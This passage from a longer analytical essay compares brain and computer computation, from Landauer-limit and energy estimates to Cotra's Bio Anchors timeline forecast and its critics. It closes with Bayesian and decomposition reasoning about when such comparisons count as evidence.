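1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. (Sandberg arrived at 1.6 × 10²² operations in 2016 because he took the minimum to be 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. That is the value one gets by using log₁₀ 2 instead of the natural logarithm.)

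Converting bit erasures into FLOP/s requires knowing how many bits each FLOP erases. At one bit per FLOP, an ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. At eight bits, the limit is about 10²¹, and if each FLOP erases as many bits as the multiplication circuits in today's chips do, it is about 10¹⁹, according to Carlsmith.

Even these figures set a limit only for computers that work like today's chips. The brain might do something in one step that a chip needs many FLOP to imitate. In theory, a machine can carry out very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits. An upper limit on the FLOP/s that would match a brain therefore requires assuming that the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP in the program that replaces it.

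Several experts told Carlsmith they were confident that the FLOP/s needed to match the brain are far below the maximum number of bits the brain can erase per second, though not all agreed. The best argument for this is that living cells use much more energy than the physical minimum. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that cells and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times that minimum for the information they handle. If this holds throughout the brain, it handles roughly 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ bits per second, which is close to the range from counting spikes. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than the maximum number of bit erasures per second, but he doesn't consider the method conclusive.

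### Traversed edges per second

Large computers often spend much of their time moving data around, and the same may be true of brains. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, therefore compared the two by communication. She used a standard test in which a computer searches a network of points joined by lines, called edges, and the score is the number of edges it follows per second. A brain cannot take the test, so she counted each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge:

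1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second

The supercomputer Sequoia held the record at the time, at 2.3 × 10¹³. By this measure, the brain was between 0.8 and 28 times as powerful as Sequoia. Grace estimated that matching the brain would cost $4,700 to $170,000 per hour.

AI Impacts, for which Grace wrote, also converted the result into FLOP/s. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each edge they traversed per second. Applying this ratio to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

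The AI Impacts estimate and the mechanistic method both start by multiplying synapses by firing rate, so the estimate is not an independent check on the method. AI Impacts in effect allows 500 to 600 FLOP per spike, while Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. The AI Impacts figure reflects how engineers balance processors and wiring in supercomputers, and there is no particular reason why a brain should have the same balance. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared communication and reached a much lower figure. He judged that the brain moves data no better than a single V100, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

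### Carlsmith's conclusions and caveats

After weighing all four methods, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and he sees a less than 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These are personal judgements, and his training is in philosophy. He consulted more than 30 experts, but they were not a representative sample, and he suspects that the way he found them favoured people who expect low requirements.

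A computer with enough FLOP/s may still have too little memory, or move data too slowly to keep its processors busy. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, storing all the synapse strengths would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's wiring at every time step.

Software is a larger obstacle than hardware. In 2020 a V100 cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them together could reach Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The Fugaku supercomputer, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, exceeded the top of his mechanistic range. But nobody had software that could make either system do everything a brain does. Training such software also takes far more computation than running it.

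### One gaming card or 20 million

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough for human-level AI. A fast card performs roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At the other extreme, imitating every neuron with Beniaguev's deep network would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 20 million such cards. Carlsmith also lists Tim Dettmers's 2015 estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s, which allows for computation in dendrites and other parts of the neuron.

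Synapse counts and firing rates cannot explain a difference of seven orders of magnitude. If 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses each second, the middle of Carlsmith's range, one gaming card provides 1 FLOP per spike and the deep networks use 20 million FLOP per spike. The two sides disagree about how much of a neuron's behaviour a program must reproduce. The high estimates include nearly all of it, while Byrnes expects that most of it is incidental.

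Beniaguev and colleagues propose an experiment that could help decide between the high and low estimates. It involves teaching a single living neuron a task their network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates. Christiano is very sceptical that a neuron could do it, and Carlsmith adds that needing a powerful system to predict something does not make that thing equally powerful, just as a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer that forecasts it.

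Memory may be a bigger problem for Byrnes's guess than speed. He has suggested that the brain's synapses are equivalent to 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters. At 4 bits each, these would need 50 to 500 gigabytes, while a top gaming card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. A system on one card would have to use fewer parameters or store most of them elsewhere and fetch them as needed.

### The energy it takes to train a person and a model

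In 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, responded to concern about AI's energy use by pointing out that training a person also takes years of life and a great deal of food. This comparison has the right form, because it sets one total against another. A year has about 8,766 hours, so over 20 years the totals are

Brain: 20 watts × 175,000 hours ≈ 3.5 megawatt-hours

Whole body: 100 watts × 175,000 hours ≈ 17.5 megawatt-hours

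The second figure corresponds to about 2,070 kilocalories of food a day. It leaves out the energy used for farming, transport and cooking, and for the homes and schools where children grow up.

The energy for a model can be estimated from its training compute, which is about 10²⁵ FLOP for DeepSeek's larger model. Suppose that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, achieves 40 percent of that in practice and draws 700 watts, and that cooling and other equipment double the power to 1,400 watts. Then

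10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds

2.5 × 10¹⁰ s × 1,400 W = 3.5 × 10¹³ joules ≈ 10 gigawatt-hours

This is nearly 3,000 times what a brain uses in 20 years and nearly 600 times what a whole body uses. The figure would be higher with less efficient chips, and it excludes failed runs and earlier experiments. But the company can make any number of copies of the model after training it once, while every person has to grow up separately. If the model does work that would otherwise require training more than 600 people, training it used less energy than training them, even if we count only the food they ate.

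*Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* divides a total by a daily rate to get the factor of a million that supposedly accounts for training time.

Comparing either total energy or average power doesn't support the factor of a million as it stands. A brain uses 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years, and a million times that is 3,500 gigawatt-hours, about 350 times the estimate for DeepSeek's model. Even counting only the first five years, when children learn to talk, a million times the brain's use of about 880 kilowatt-hours is 880 gigawatt-hours. In terms of power, a training run that uses 10 gigawatt-hours over 90 days draws an average of 4.6 megawatts, or 230,000 times the power of a brain. A run that used 43 gigawatt-hours in the same time would reach a factor of a million. But comparing power ignores how long people take to learn, and allowing for 20 years instead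 of 90 days would reduce the million to about 12,000.

### The energy it takes to run them

A brain's 20 watts are best compared with the power of a model in use. With the same chips and overheads as before, running a copy of DeepSeek's model at 50 tokens a second takes about 18 watts if the chips achieve 40 percent of their maximum speed. Producing text often leaves the chips partly idle, and if they achieve 10 percent, it takes about 70 watts. A model in use can therefore draw about as much power as a brain, although they do different work.

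Energy per operation is a less reliable comparison. Dividing 20 watts by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per FLOP for the brain, compared with 7 × 10⁻¹³ for the 700-watt chip, so the brain appears 35 times more efficient. Using the low end of Carlsmith's mechanistic range instead makes the chip about three times more efficient, while using the high end makes the brain 3,500 times more efficient. The calculation also treats computing power that would be enough to match the brain as the number of operations the brain performs.

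A large advantage for the brain would not make human-level AI impractical. A computer that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, much less than most skilled workers earn in rich countries.

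## From brain computation to a forecast date

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, is the best-known attempt to use brain FLOP/s to forecast when advanced AI will arrive. It uses Carlsmith's estimate as an input. Cotra asked when a developer could afford the computation to train "transformative AI", a model with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Her benchmark was a tenfold rise in economic growth, from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent.

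She first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020. She then projected when bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make the training affordable.

### The six anchors

A biological anchor is an estimate of the compute needed to train human-level AI, based on a biological quantity. It is unclear what counts as "training" a brain, so Cotra used six anchors and gave each a probability of being roughly right.

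| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times what a brain computes by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A model somewhat larger than a brain, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
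| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Everything that animal nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | Higher | 10% |

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a widely used summary, gives slightly different medians, a lower short-horizon weight (15 percent), and a higher long-horizon weight (20 percent).

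The three neural network anchors carry most of the weight. They rest on one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the computation the model does per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. H is the horizon, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples. For the medium horizon, the calculation goes as follows:

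1. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She assumed that human designs would be about ten times less efficient, so F = 10¹⁶.
2. From the usual ratio of computation to parameters in neural networks, she divided F by about 30. This gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain.
3. Experiments on how data requirements grow with model size suggested about 1,700 × P^0.8 examples, or 6.5 × 10¹⁴.
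4. The middle of the medium range of horizons is 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds.

The product is about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra combined a range of values for each input instead of these single values, and got a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, this may be about a second. Cotra thought it might be years for a transformative model, which would have to pick up new skills as efficiently as a person does. Evolution presumably selected animals for that ability over generations lasting months or years, and it might take as long to tell which of two models is the better learner. On the other hand, a person can give feedback long before the results of a decision are known, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. She called the horizon her biggest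 source of uncertainty, and her three ranges together span nine orders of magnitude. (Her text starts the long range at 8.8 hours, but the median of one year that she gives for it fits a start at about 12 days.)

The genome anchor uses the same formula with 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome, and a horizon of 1 to 32 years. Cotra doubted this anchor because it implied a result that nobody had achieved by 2020, despite various attempts. A mouse genome is about as large as a human one. If the genome set the number of examples, a model about a tenth the size of a mouse's brain could learn to pick up new video games as fast as people do, and training it would cost $2.25 million by her estimate (though her inputs multiply to $2.7 million).

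For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she put at 10,000 FLOP/s:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The last factor is about 600 million years, rounded down. She considered this anchor the least carefully researched of the six and saw errors in both directions. The total could be too high, because natural populations are much larger than a search for intelligence would need and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. But it may also leave out relevant computation, such as whatever went on in the precursors of neurons. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* adds that the total doesn't include the computation needed to simulate the environment in which the animals evolved. That could be a large amount, so 10⁴¹ is not a safe upper limit.

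Some later accounts get the anchors wrong. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, refers to five anchors and gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP for evolution. The 10⁴⁵ figure may come from a separate estimate by Erdil, which *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists beside Cotra's 10⁴¹.

### Lifetime compute and real training runs

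The lifetime anchor is the simplest of the six, and the only one that real training runs have already overtaken. Cotra took a billion seconds, or 32 years, as the time an infant needs to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

Over Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the total runs from 10²² to 10²⁶.

Cotra did not expect 10²⁴ FLOP to be enough, because existing models needed far more experience than one lifetime provides. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, or 100 lifetimes. For AlphaStar she gives 10,000 lifetimes. The 13,300 years derived earlier from its technical details equal only about 420 lifetimes, but that still supports her point. She also cited a brief comparison by Paul Christiano of human technologies with their natural counterparts, in which the human versions cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much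 to make. Babies may also start with useful knowledge from evolution. She therefore raised the median by three orders of magnitude, which she called a somewhat arbitrary choice.

She then corrected all the anchors for what companies had already tried. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP without being transformative, so she set the probability of any lower requirement to zero. She also reduced the probabilities between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, because she thought some company would probably have paid for a training run of that size if it promised enormous profits. The correction removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

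Since then, training runs have passed the unadjusted figure of 10²⁴ by a wide margin:

| Training run | FLOP | Multiple of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| Google's PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | over 10²⁶ | over 100 |
| Largest runs of late 2026 | perhaps 10²⁷ | perhaps 1,000 |

The figure for PaLM comes from Epoch AI. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are outside estimates, because OpenAI keeps the real numbers secret. The last row is an extrapolation from GPT-4.5 at 3.6-fold growth a year, the recent rate for physical compute in Epoch AI's data.

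Training PaLM took more computation than a brain performs in its first 32 years, by Carlsmith's best guess, and training GPT-4.5 took more than even the top of his range implies. Yet the world economy is still growing far less than 30 percent a year. So the simplest assumption linking brain computation to a forecast date, that equal computation produces equal ability, is false for the training methods companies have used, unless the brain computes even more than Carlsmith's range allows. It is unclear from these training runs why the assumption fails. The brain may learn more from each operation or inherit more from evolution.

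Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor is harder to test because it is stated in terms of 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have improved threefold every year since then, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or about 70 times the adjusted median. This counts against the lifetime anchor but does not refute it, since Cotra allowed for much higher values. The adjusted figure for the run is still about one-fourteenth of the median for the short-horizon anchor, so results so far provide little evidence about the other five anchors.

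### When the compute becomes affordable

Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes the assumptions behind the second half of the forecast:

- **Spending.** The most expensive training run costs $1 billion by 2025. After that the amount doubles every two years, until it reaches 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy.
- **Price.** The cost of a given amount of computation halves every 2.5 years.
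- **Algorithms.** The compute needed for a given result halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

As yearly multiples, these are about 1.4 for spending, 1.3 for price and 1.3 for algorithms. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, therefore grows by a factor of 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.4 a year.

Combining both halves, Cotra estimated a probability of about 8 percent that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The probability reached 50 percent in 2052, and she rounded her own median to 2050. Two years later she moved it to 2040.

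### What the date depends on

A short formula reproduces the main result:

years = orders of magnitude to cross ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

Alexander estimates that the largest models of 2020 were about 12 orders of magnitude short of human-level AI, which is roughly the gap between GPT-3 and the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra's growth rate, a factor of 2.4 per year, is about 0.38 orders of magnitude per year (log₁₀ 2.4 ≈ 0.38). Closing the gap at that rate would take about 32 years (12 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 32). Counting from 2020, that gives 2052.

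The exact match with her median is partly luck. In her model, growth is faster than the constant rate until 2025, as spending catches up with what large companies can afford, and slower once spending and algorithms reach their ceilings. These two differences roughly cancel out.

Each tenfold increase in the compute requirement delays the forecast date by 1 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 2.6 years. For the neural network anchors, a tenfold increase in the brain estimate, F, delays it by nearly twice as long, because a larger F also means more parameters, which need more training examples. Training compute therefore grows as F to the power of 1.8. If Carlsmith's figure were wrong by a factor of 100, the anchors would move by 3.6 orders of magnitude and the date by nine to ten years.

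Effective compute actually grew about 10.7-fold a year, according to the figures Alexander uses. At this rate, 12 orders of magnitude take 12 years instead of 32, and the forecast moves from 2052 to 2032. Correcting the growth rate shifts the forecast twice as far as a hundredfold error in the brain estimate would have. It also makes such an error less important, because each order of magnitude now shifts the date by only one year.

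The choice of anchor affects the forecast date more than the brain estimate does. The lifetime and evolution medians are 13 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 34 years to cover at the slower rate and 13 years at the faster one. Measuring the brain more accurately would not help anyone choose between the two anchors.

Hadshar's own study shows the same sensitivity in the full model. In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, including 80 "superforecasters" chosen for their record of accurate predictions. Several questions matched inputs to Cotra's model. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years and computing prices to halve every 4.1 years, though they were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms. Using their median answers with Cotra's anchors moved the model's date from 2050 to about 2090.

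The superforecasters' inputs soon proved inaccurate. They expected the largest training run up to the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimate of actual spending had already passed that by 2023. When asked directly, they gave transformative AI a 3.75 percent chance of arriving by 2070, while Cotra's model gives about 35 percent with their inputs.

### Why the growth rate was too low

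In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach in a report for Open Philanthropy. He treated AI progress as growth in effective compute and added a feedback loop, in which AI systems take over part of the research that improves software and chips. According to Alexander, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander writes that Davidson also predicted it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

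John Crox checked Davidson's model against newer data in 2025. His report card, *Takeoff speeds update*, raises the growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, based on Epoch AI's figures. The updated model predicts full automation of the economy around 2030 instead of around 2040. Crox also updated the share of research tasks that AI can already do, so faster compute growth does not explain the whole shift.

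Alexander's retrospective builds on Crox's work, but he misstates the expected growth rate when explaining why the forecast was wrong. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year, when it actually got 10.7 times better. The 3.6 is Epoch AI's figure for growth in physical compute alone, which he had multiplied by 3.0 for algorithms to get 10.7. Cotra's inputs give 2.4, close to the 2.5 that Crox reports for Davidson. The forecast was therefore further off than Alexander's comparison suggests.

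He mainly blames Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which was 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI's is 3-fold. She had warned that she had spent the least time on this component. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who took six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it was as accurate as AlexNet, a network from 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation required therefore halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

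Cotra then assumed slower progress than her source had found, because she reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow test such as image recognition, but nobody could measure progress towards a transformative model that did not exist yet. Her reasoning was sensible, but she adjusted the estimate in the wrong direction. Alexander explains that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already made the obvious improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019.

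The formula shows how much each error contributed:

| Physical compute | Algorithms | Combined yearly growth | Year for 12 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 1.8 | Cotra, 1.3 | 2.4 | 2052 |
| Cotra, 1.8 | Hernandez and Brown, 1.7 | 3.1 | 2044 |
| Epoch AI, 3.6 | Cotra, 1.3 | 4.7 | 2038 |
| Cotra, 1.8 | Epoch AI, 3.0 | 5.5 | 2036 |
| Epoch AI, 3.6 | Epoch AI, 3.0 | 10.7 | 2032 |

Correcting the algorithms alone brings the date forward by 16 years, so Alexander is right that this change would have brought the forecast close. But correcting physical compute alone brings it forward by 14 years. He says Cotra came close on spending and price but left out the growing length of training runs. These smaller differences multiply to a factor of two every year, or 1,000 over a decade. Some of this growth cannot last, because a company can't keep lengthening its training runs without falling behind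 competitors who start later with better chips.

Algorithmic progress is still hard to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, compares three estimates that agree quite well, with halving times of 6 to 8 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes severalfold gains per year, possibly tenfold or more, partly from better data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls after a model first reaches it.

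If algorithms improved 60-fold a year and physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year, covering the 12 orders of magnitude would have taken about five years, and transformative AI would have been due in 2025. Either the distance is greater than 12 orders of magnitude, or catching up with a known result is easier than reaching a new one. The second explanation is plausible because developers can learn from a leading model's published methods and train on its outputs. The rate of catching up is therefore a poor basis for forecasting progress at the frontier.

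### The dispute over the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, criticized the whole approach in 2021. According to Alexander, he distrusted the anchors and expected a new way of building AI that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. He also argued that if existing methods needed until the 2050s, the many people looking for better ones would probably find one first, so the date should be earlier than Cotra's whether or not deep learning was enough.

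Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that much of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. In the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on timelines. He argued that training one giant model with known algorithms is a brute-force approach, so the date when it becomes affordable is a rough latest date for transformative AI.

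Read this way, the report has held up well so far, because developments that have gone faster than Cotra expected only bring the date forward. But the argument gives no earliest date. Readers who took the 8 percent chance by 2030 as a reason not to hurry were relying on the growth rate, which is the weakest part of the calculation.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model amounted to assuming that Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. Alexander did not fully understand the objection, since every forecast has background assumptions. With Cotra's inputs, however, the objection was strong. If chip prices had stopped falling in 2020, effective compute would have grown 1.8-fold a year and the forecast date would have moved from 2052 to 2066. In her model, falling prices are also the only source of rapid growth in physical compute once spending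 reaches its ceiling. With Epoch AI's rates, the same halt in price declines would delay the date by less than two years. Nostalgebraist also mentioned briefly that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data and correctly expected algorithms to improve faster. He also pointed out that Cotra used wide distributions for the anchors but single values for the rates at which prices fall and algorithms improve. The final range was therefore too narrow. Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis with distributions for these rates might have identified them as the critical inputs. It would have shown how strongly the date responds to them, but only a wide enough range would have included the correct value. A range from 1.2 to 1.7 covers both Cotra's assumptions and the result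 from image classifiers, but it does not include 3.

Alexander defends about half of the report. Computing power drove progress after 2020, as Cotra expected, and no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. He also argues that her strange anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest cancel out and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives nearly the same date.

The average exponent of the six medians is 34.6 with Cotra's weights and 34.3 with equal weights. The median for the medium-horizon anchor alone has an exponent of 34.5. At 2.4-fold growth, the largest of these differences shifts the forecast date by less than a year.

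A reply on LessWrong disputes what the cancellation proves. Averaging works well when several sound methods measure the same thing with some random error, or when one of several reasonable possibilities must be true. But the computing done by nematodes has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to design an intelligent machine, and if a procedure produces an estimate from it, there is reason to distrust the procedure's other estimates too. The reply compares this to an economist who forecasts normal growth but includes a 10 percent chance of the Second Coming and a 10 percent chance that aliens will arrive with advanced technology. A government would want to replace that economist even if the middle of the forecast looked sensible.

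The objection is fair as it applies to the method. The medium-horizon anchor gives the same date by itself, so the evolution anchor can't have caused the error. But the medium-horizon anchor also needs its own justification. Its 8.8-hour horizon is the middle of a range that Cotra chose "somewhat arbitrarily".

Alexander tries to test the horizons against data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long they would take a person. Models could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day, so he considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out. But he confuses the length of the finished task, which METR measures, with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training. A model trained largely to predict the next token has a very short horizon in Cotra's sense,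 and by late 2026 the best such models, after further training, often completed software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. If anything, this supports her suggestion that skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer ones.

The same LessWrong reply argues that something like Yudkowsky's new paradigm did arrive in 2024, when companies began to let models reason at length before answering. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Alexander thinks the trend changed, but not by enough to upset a forecast measured in orders of magnitude. Another commenter adds that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so companies can't scale it up as they did training. Cotra's model had no input for computation used in answering, so it would not have included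 any gain from longer reasoning.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defends the framework from his own experience with it. He recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet soon after it appeared, replacing the inputs he disagreed with, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky answered that if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, its users might as well admit that their intuition comes first. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Both can be right, because users of the spreadsheet have to state a growth rate and a requirement, which others can then check, but they can choose the requirement from a range of 13 orders of magnitude.

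## When such a comparison is evidence for a forecast

Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people can learn anything from a spreadsheet that can produce either 2030 or 2050. The same doubt applies to any ratio between a brain and a machine. A ratio, however large, is evidence for a forecast only if it would probably have been different had the forecast been false.

Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

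odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if the forecast is true ÷ probability of the observation if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It equals 1 for an observation that has no bearing on the forecast.

### A striking ratio that changes almost nothing

Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance to the forecast that present methods will not produce human-level AI by 2040. She then learns that a frontier model trains on more than 100,000 times as many words as a child hears. If the forecast is true because the methods lack something that children have, a gap of this size is very likely, say 95 percent. But it is also likely if the forecast is false. Text is cheap compared with chips, so a company would use nearly all the text it could get even if its methods were good enough. If that probability is 90 percent, then

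odds after = 1 × (0.95 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 1.06,

which is a probability of 51 percent.

The probabilities are invented, but recent history supports a high value for the second one. The gap grew between 2023 and 2026 while models became far more capable, so a very large gap is compatible with fast progress.

The driving test that Byrnes proposed, with 18 virtual years followed by 30 hours in a real car, would be more informative. Suppose researchers run the test in 2030, and an algorithm has a 5 percent chance of passing if the forecast is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false. A pass would lower the probability that the forecast is true from 50 to 11 percent, and a failure would raise it to 61 percent.

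Several comparisons together may also add less evidence than they seem to. If comparisons of words, driving miles, StarCraft games and robot demonstrations were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they would raise the probability from 50 to 84 percent. If all four merely reflect engineers' tendency to use a lot of data when they can get it, the last three add nothing and the probability rises only to 60 percent.

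A similar problem affects arguments for a particular date. In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a LessWrong post about Bio Anchors and related forecasts, one commenter points out that people will produce weak arguments for any given year regardless of when human-level AI arrives, so the existence of such an argument should change few minds. Another replies that someone who starts with almost no information can reasonably learn a lot even from a rough argument, if it has some connection to reality. Both points are compatible with the definition, since a rough calculation is useful if different facts would have led to a different date, but not if its maker would have adjusted it until the date looked right.

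### One gap, several conclusions

The original version of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* said that Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, draw nearly opposite conclusions from the data gap. It said Byrnes infers that much better algorithms remain to be discovered, while Bouchard infers that human-level AI is not near, because nobody knows how to close the gap.

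Byrnes replied that this was not his argument. He had brought up driving to point out that human-level AI does not exist yet. His low estimate of the hardware it needs comes mainly from guessing how much the brain computes. He also thought his view and Bouchard's were compatible. The post now says both believe something fundamental is missing but disagree about what this means for risk and timelines.

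Patel draws a third conclusion in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that companies can automate much office work without closing the gap. Forethought expects AI systems to close it themselves by doing AI research. Each conclusion needs its own bridging premise:

| Writer | Conclusion | Bridging premise | What would count against the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, as the post reads him | Much better algorithms await discovery | People learn from little data because of the brain's algorithm, and researchers can find a similar one | Models learn as efficiently as people once they are large enough |
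| Bouchard | Human-level AI is distant | Human-level AI needs the missing algorithm, and nobody will find it soon | Someone finds it, or AI matches people without it |
| Patel | Companies can automate much office work | Office tasks are common enough for companies to collect examples of them | Models keep failing at common tasks after training on them |
| Forethought | Automated research will close the gap | AI can make progress in AI research while it still learns inefficiently | Automated research stalls for lack of data |

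All four writers accept that the gap exists, and we would expect it under each of their views. The likelihood ratio between any two views is therefore close to 1, so a more exact count of words or tokens would not settle which view is right.

Evidence about the premises is more useful. Patel's premise is that some jobs are predictable enough to automate with many examples, while others regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data. He puts software engineering in the second group and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Forethought's premise is that running more research experiments takes more computing power but not more data, since every experiment can use the same corpus.

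Byrnes and Bouchard differ mainly on how long the discovery will take, and the size of the gap is not evidence about that. A commenter on the LessWrong post notes that someone could invent the missing method at any time and that companies could then scale it up within a year, as they did in 2025 with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### Splitting an estimate into parts

Every calculation in the earlier sections splits a hard quantity into smaller ones, on the assumption that people estimate the parts better than the whole. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) tested this in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* and found that decomposition could improve accuracy when people supplied the parts and a computer combined them. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, examined when it helps and when it does harm.

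MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them either to guess a number directly or to estimate parts that the researchers then multiplied. The ten problems included the number of US presidents and the number of bushels of wheat the world produces in a year. The researchers measured accuracy by the factor by which an estimate was too high or too low. They also reanalysed the 1975 study and another from 1988.

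| Study | Type of problem | Number of problems | Direct guess off by a factor of | Estimate from parts off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Very large, uncertain numbers | 3 | 18 | 5.7 |
| 1975 | Other | 1 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 1988 | Very large, uncertain numbers | 6 | 99 | 3.0 |
| 1988 | Smaller, better-known numbers | 5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1994 | Very large numbers | 6 | 27 | 5.8 |
| 1994 | Smaller numbers | 4 | 3.3 | 6.5 |

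The last two rows are geometric means of the published results for each problem. They show a typical improvement of a little under fivefold for very large numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong call it 20-fold, but they subtracted one error factor from the other and took the median difference. For car accidents, for example, they subtracted 1.9 from 93 and reported a reduction of 91, although the estimate had become 50 times more accurate.

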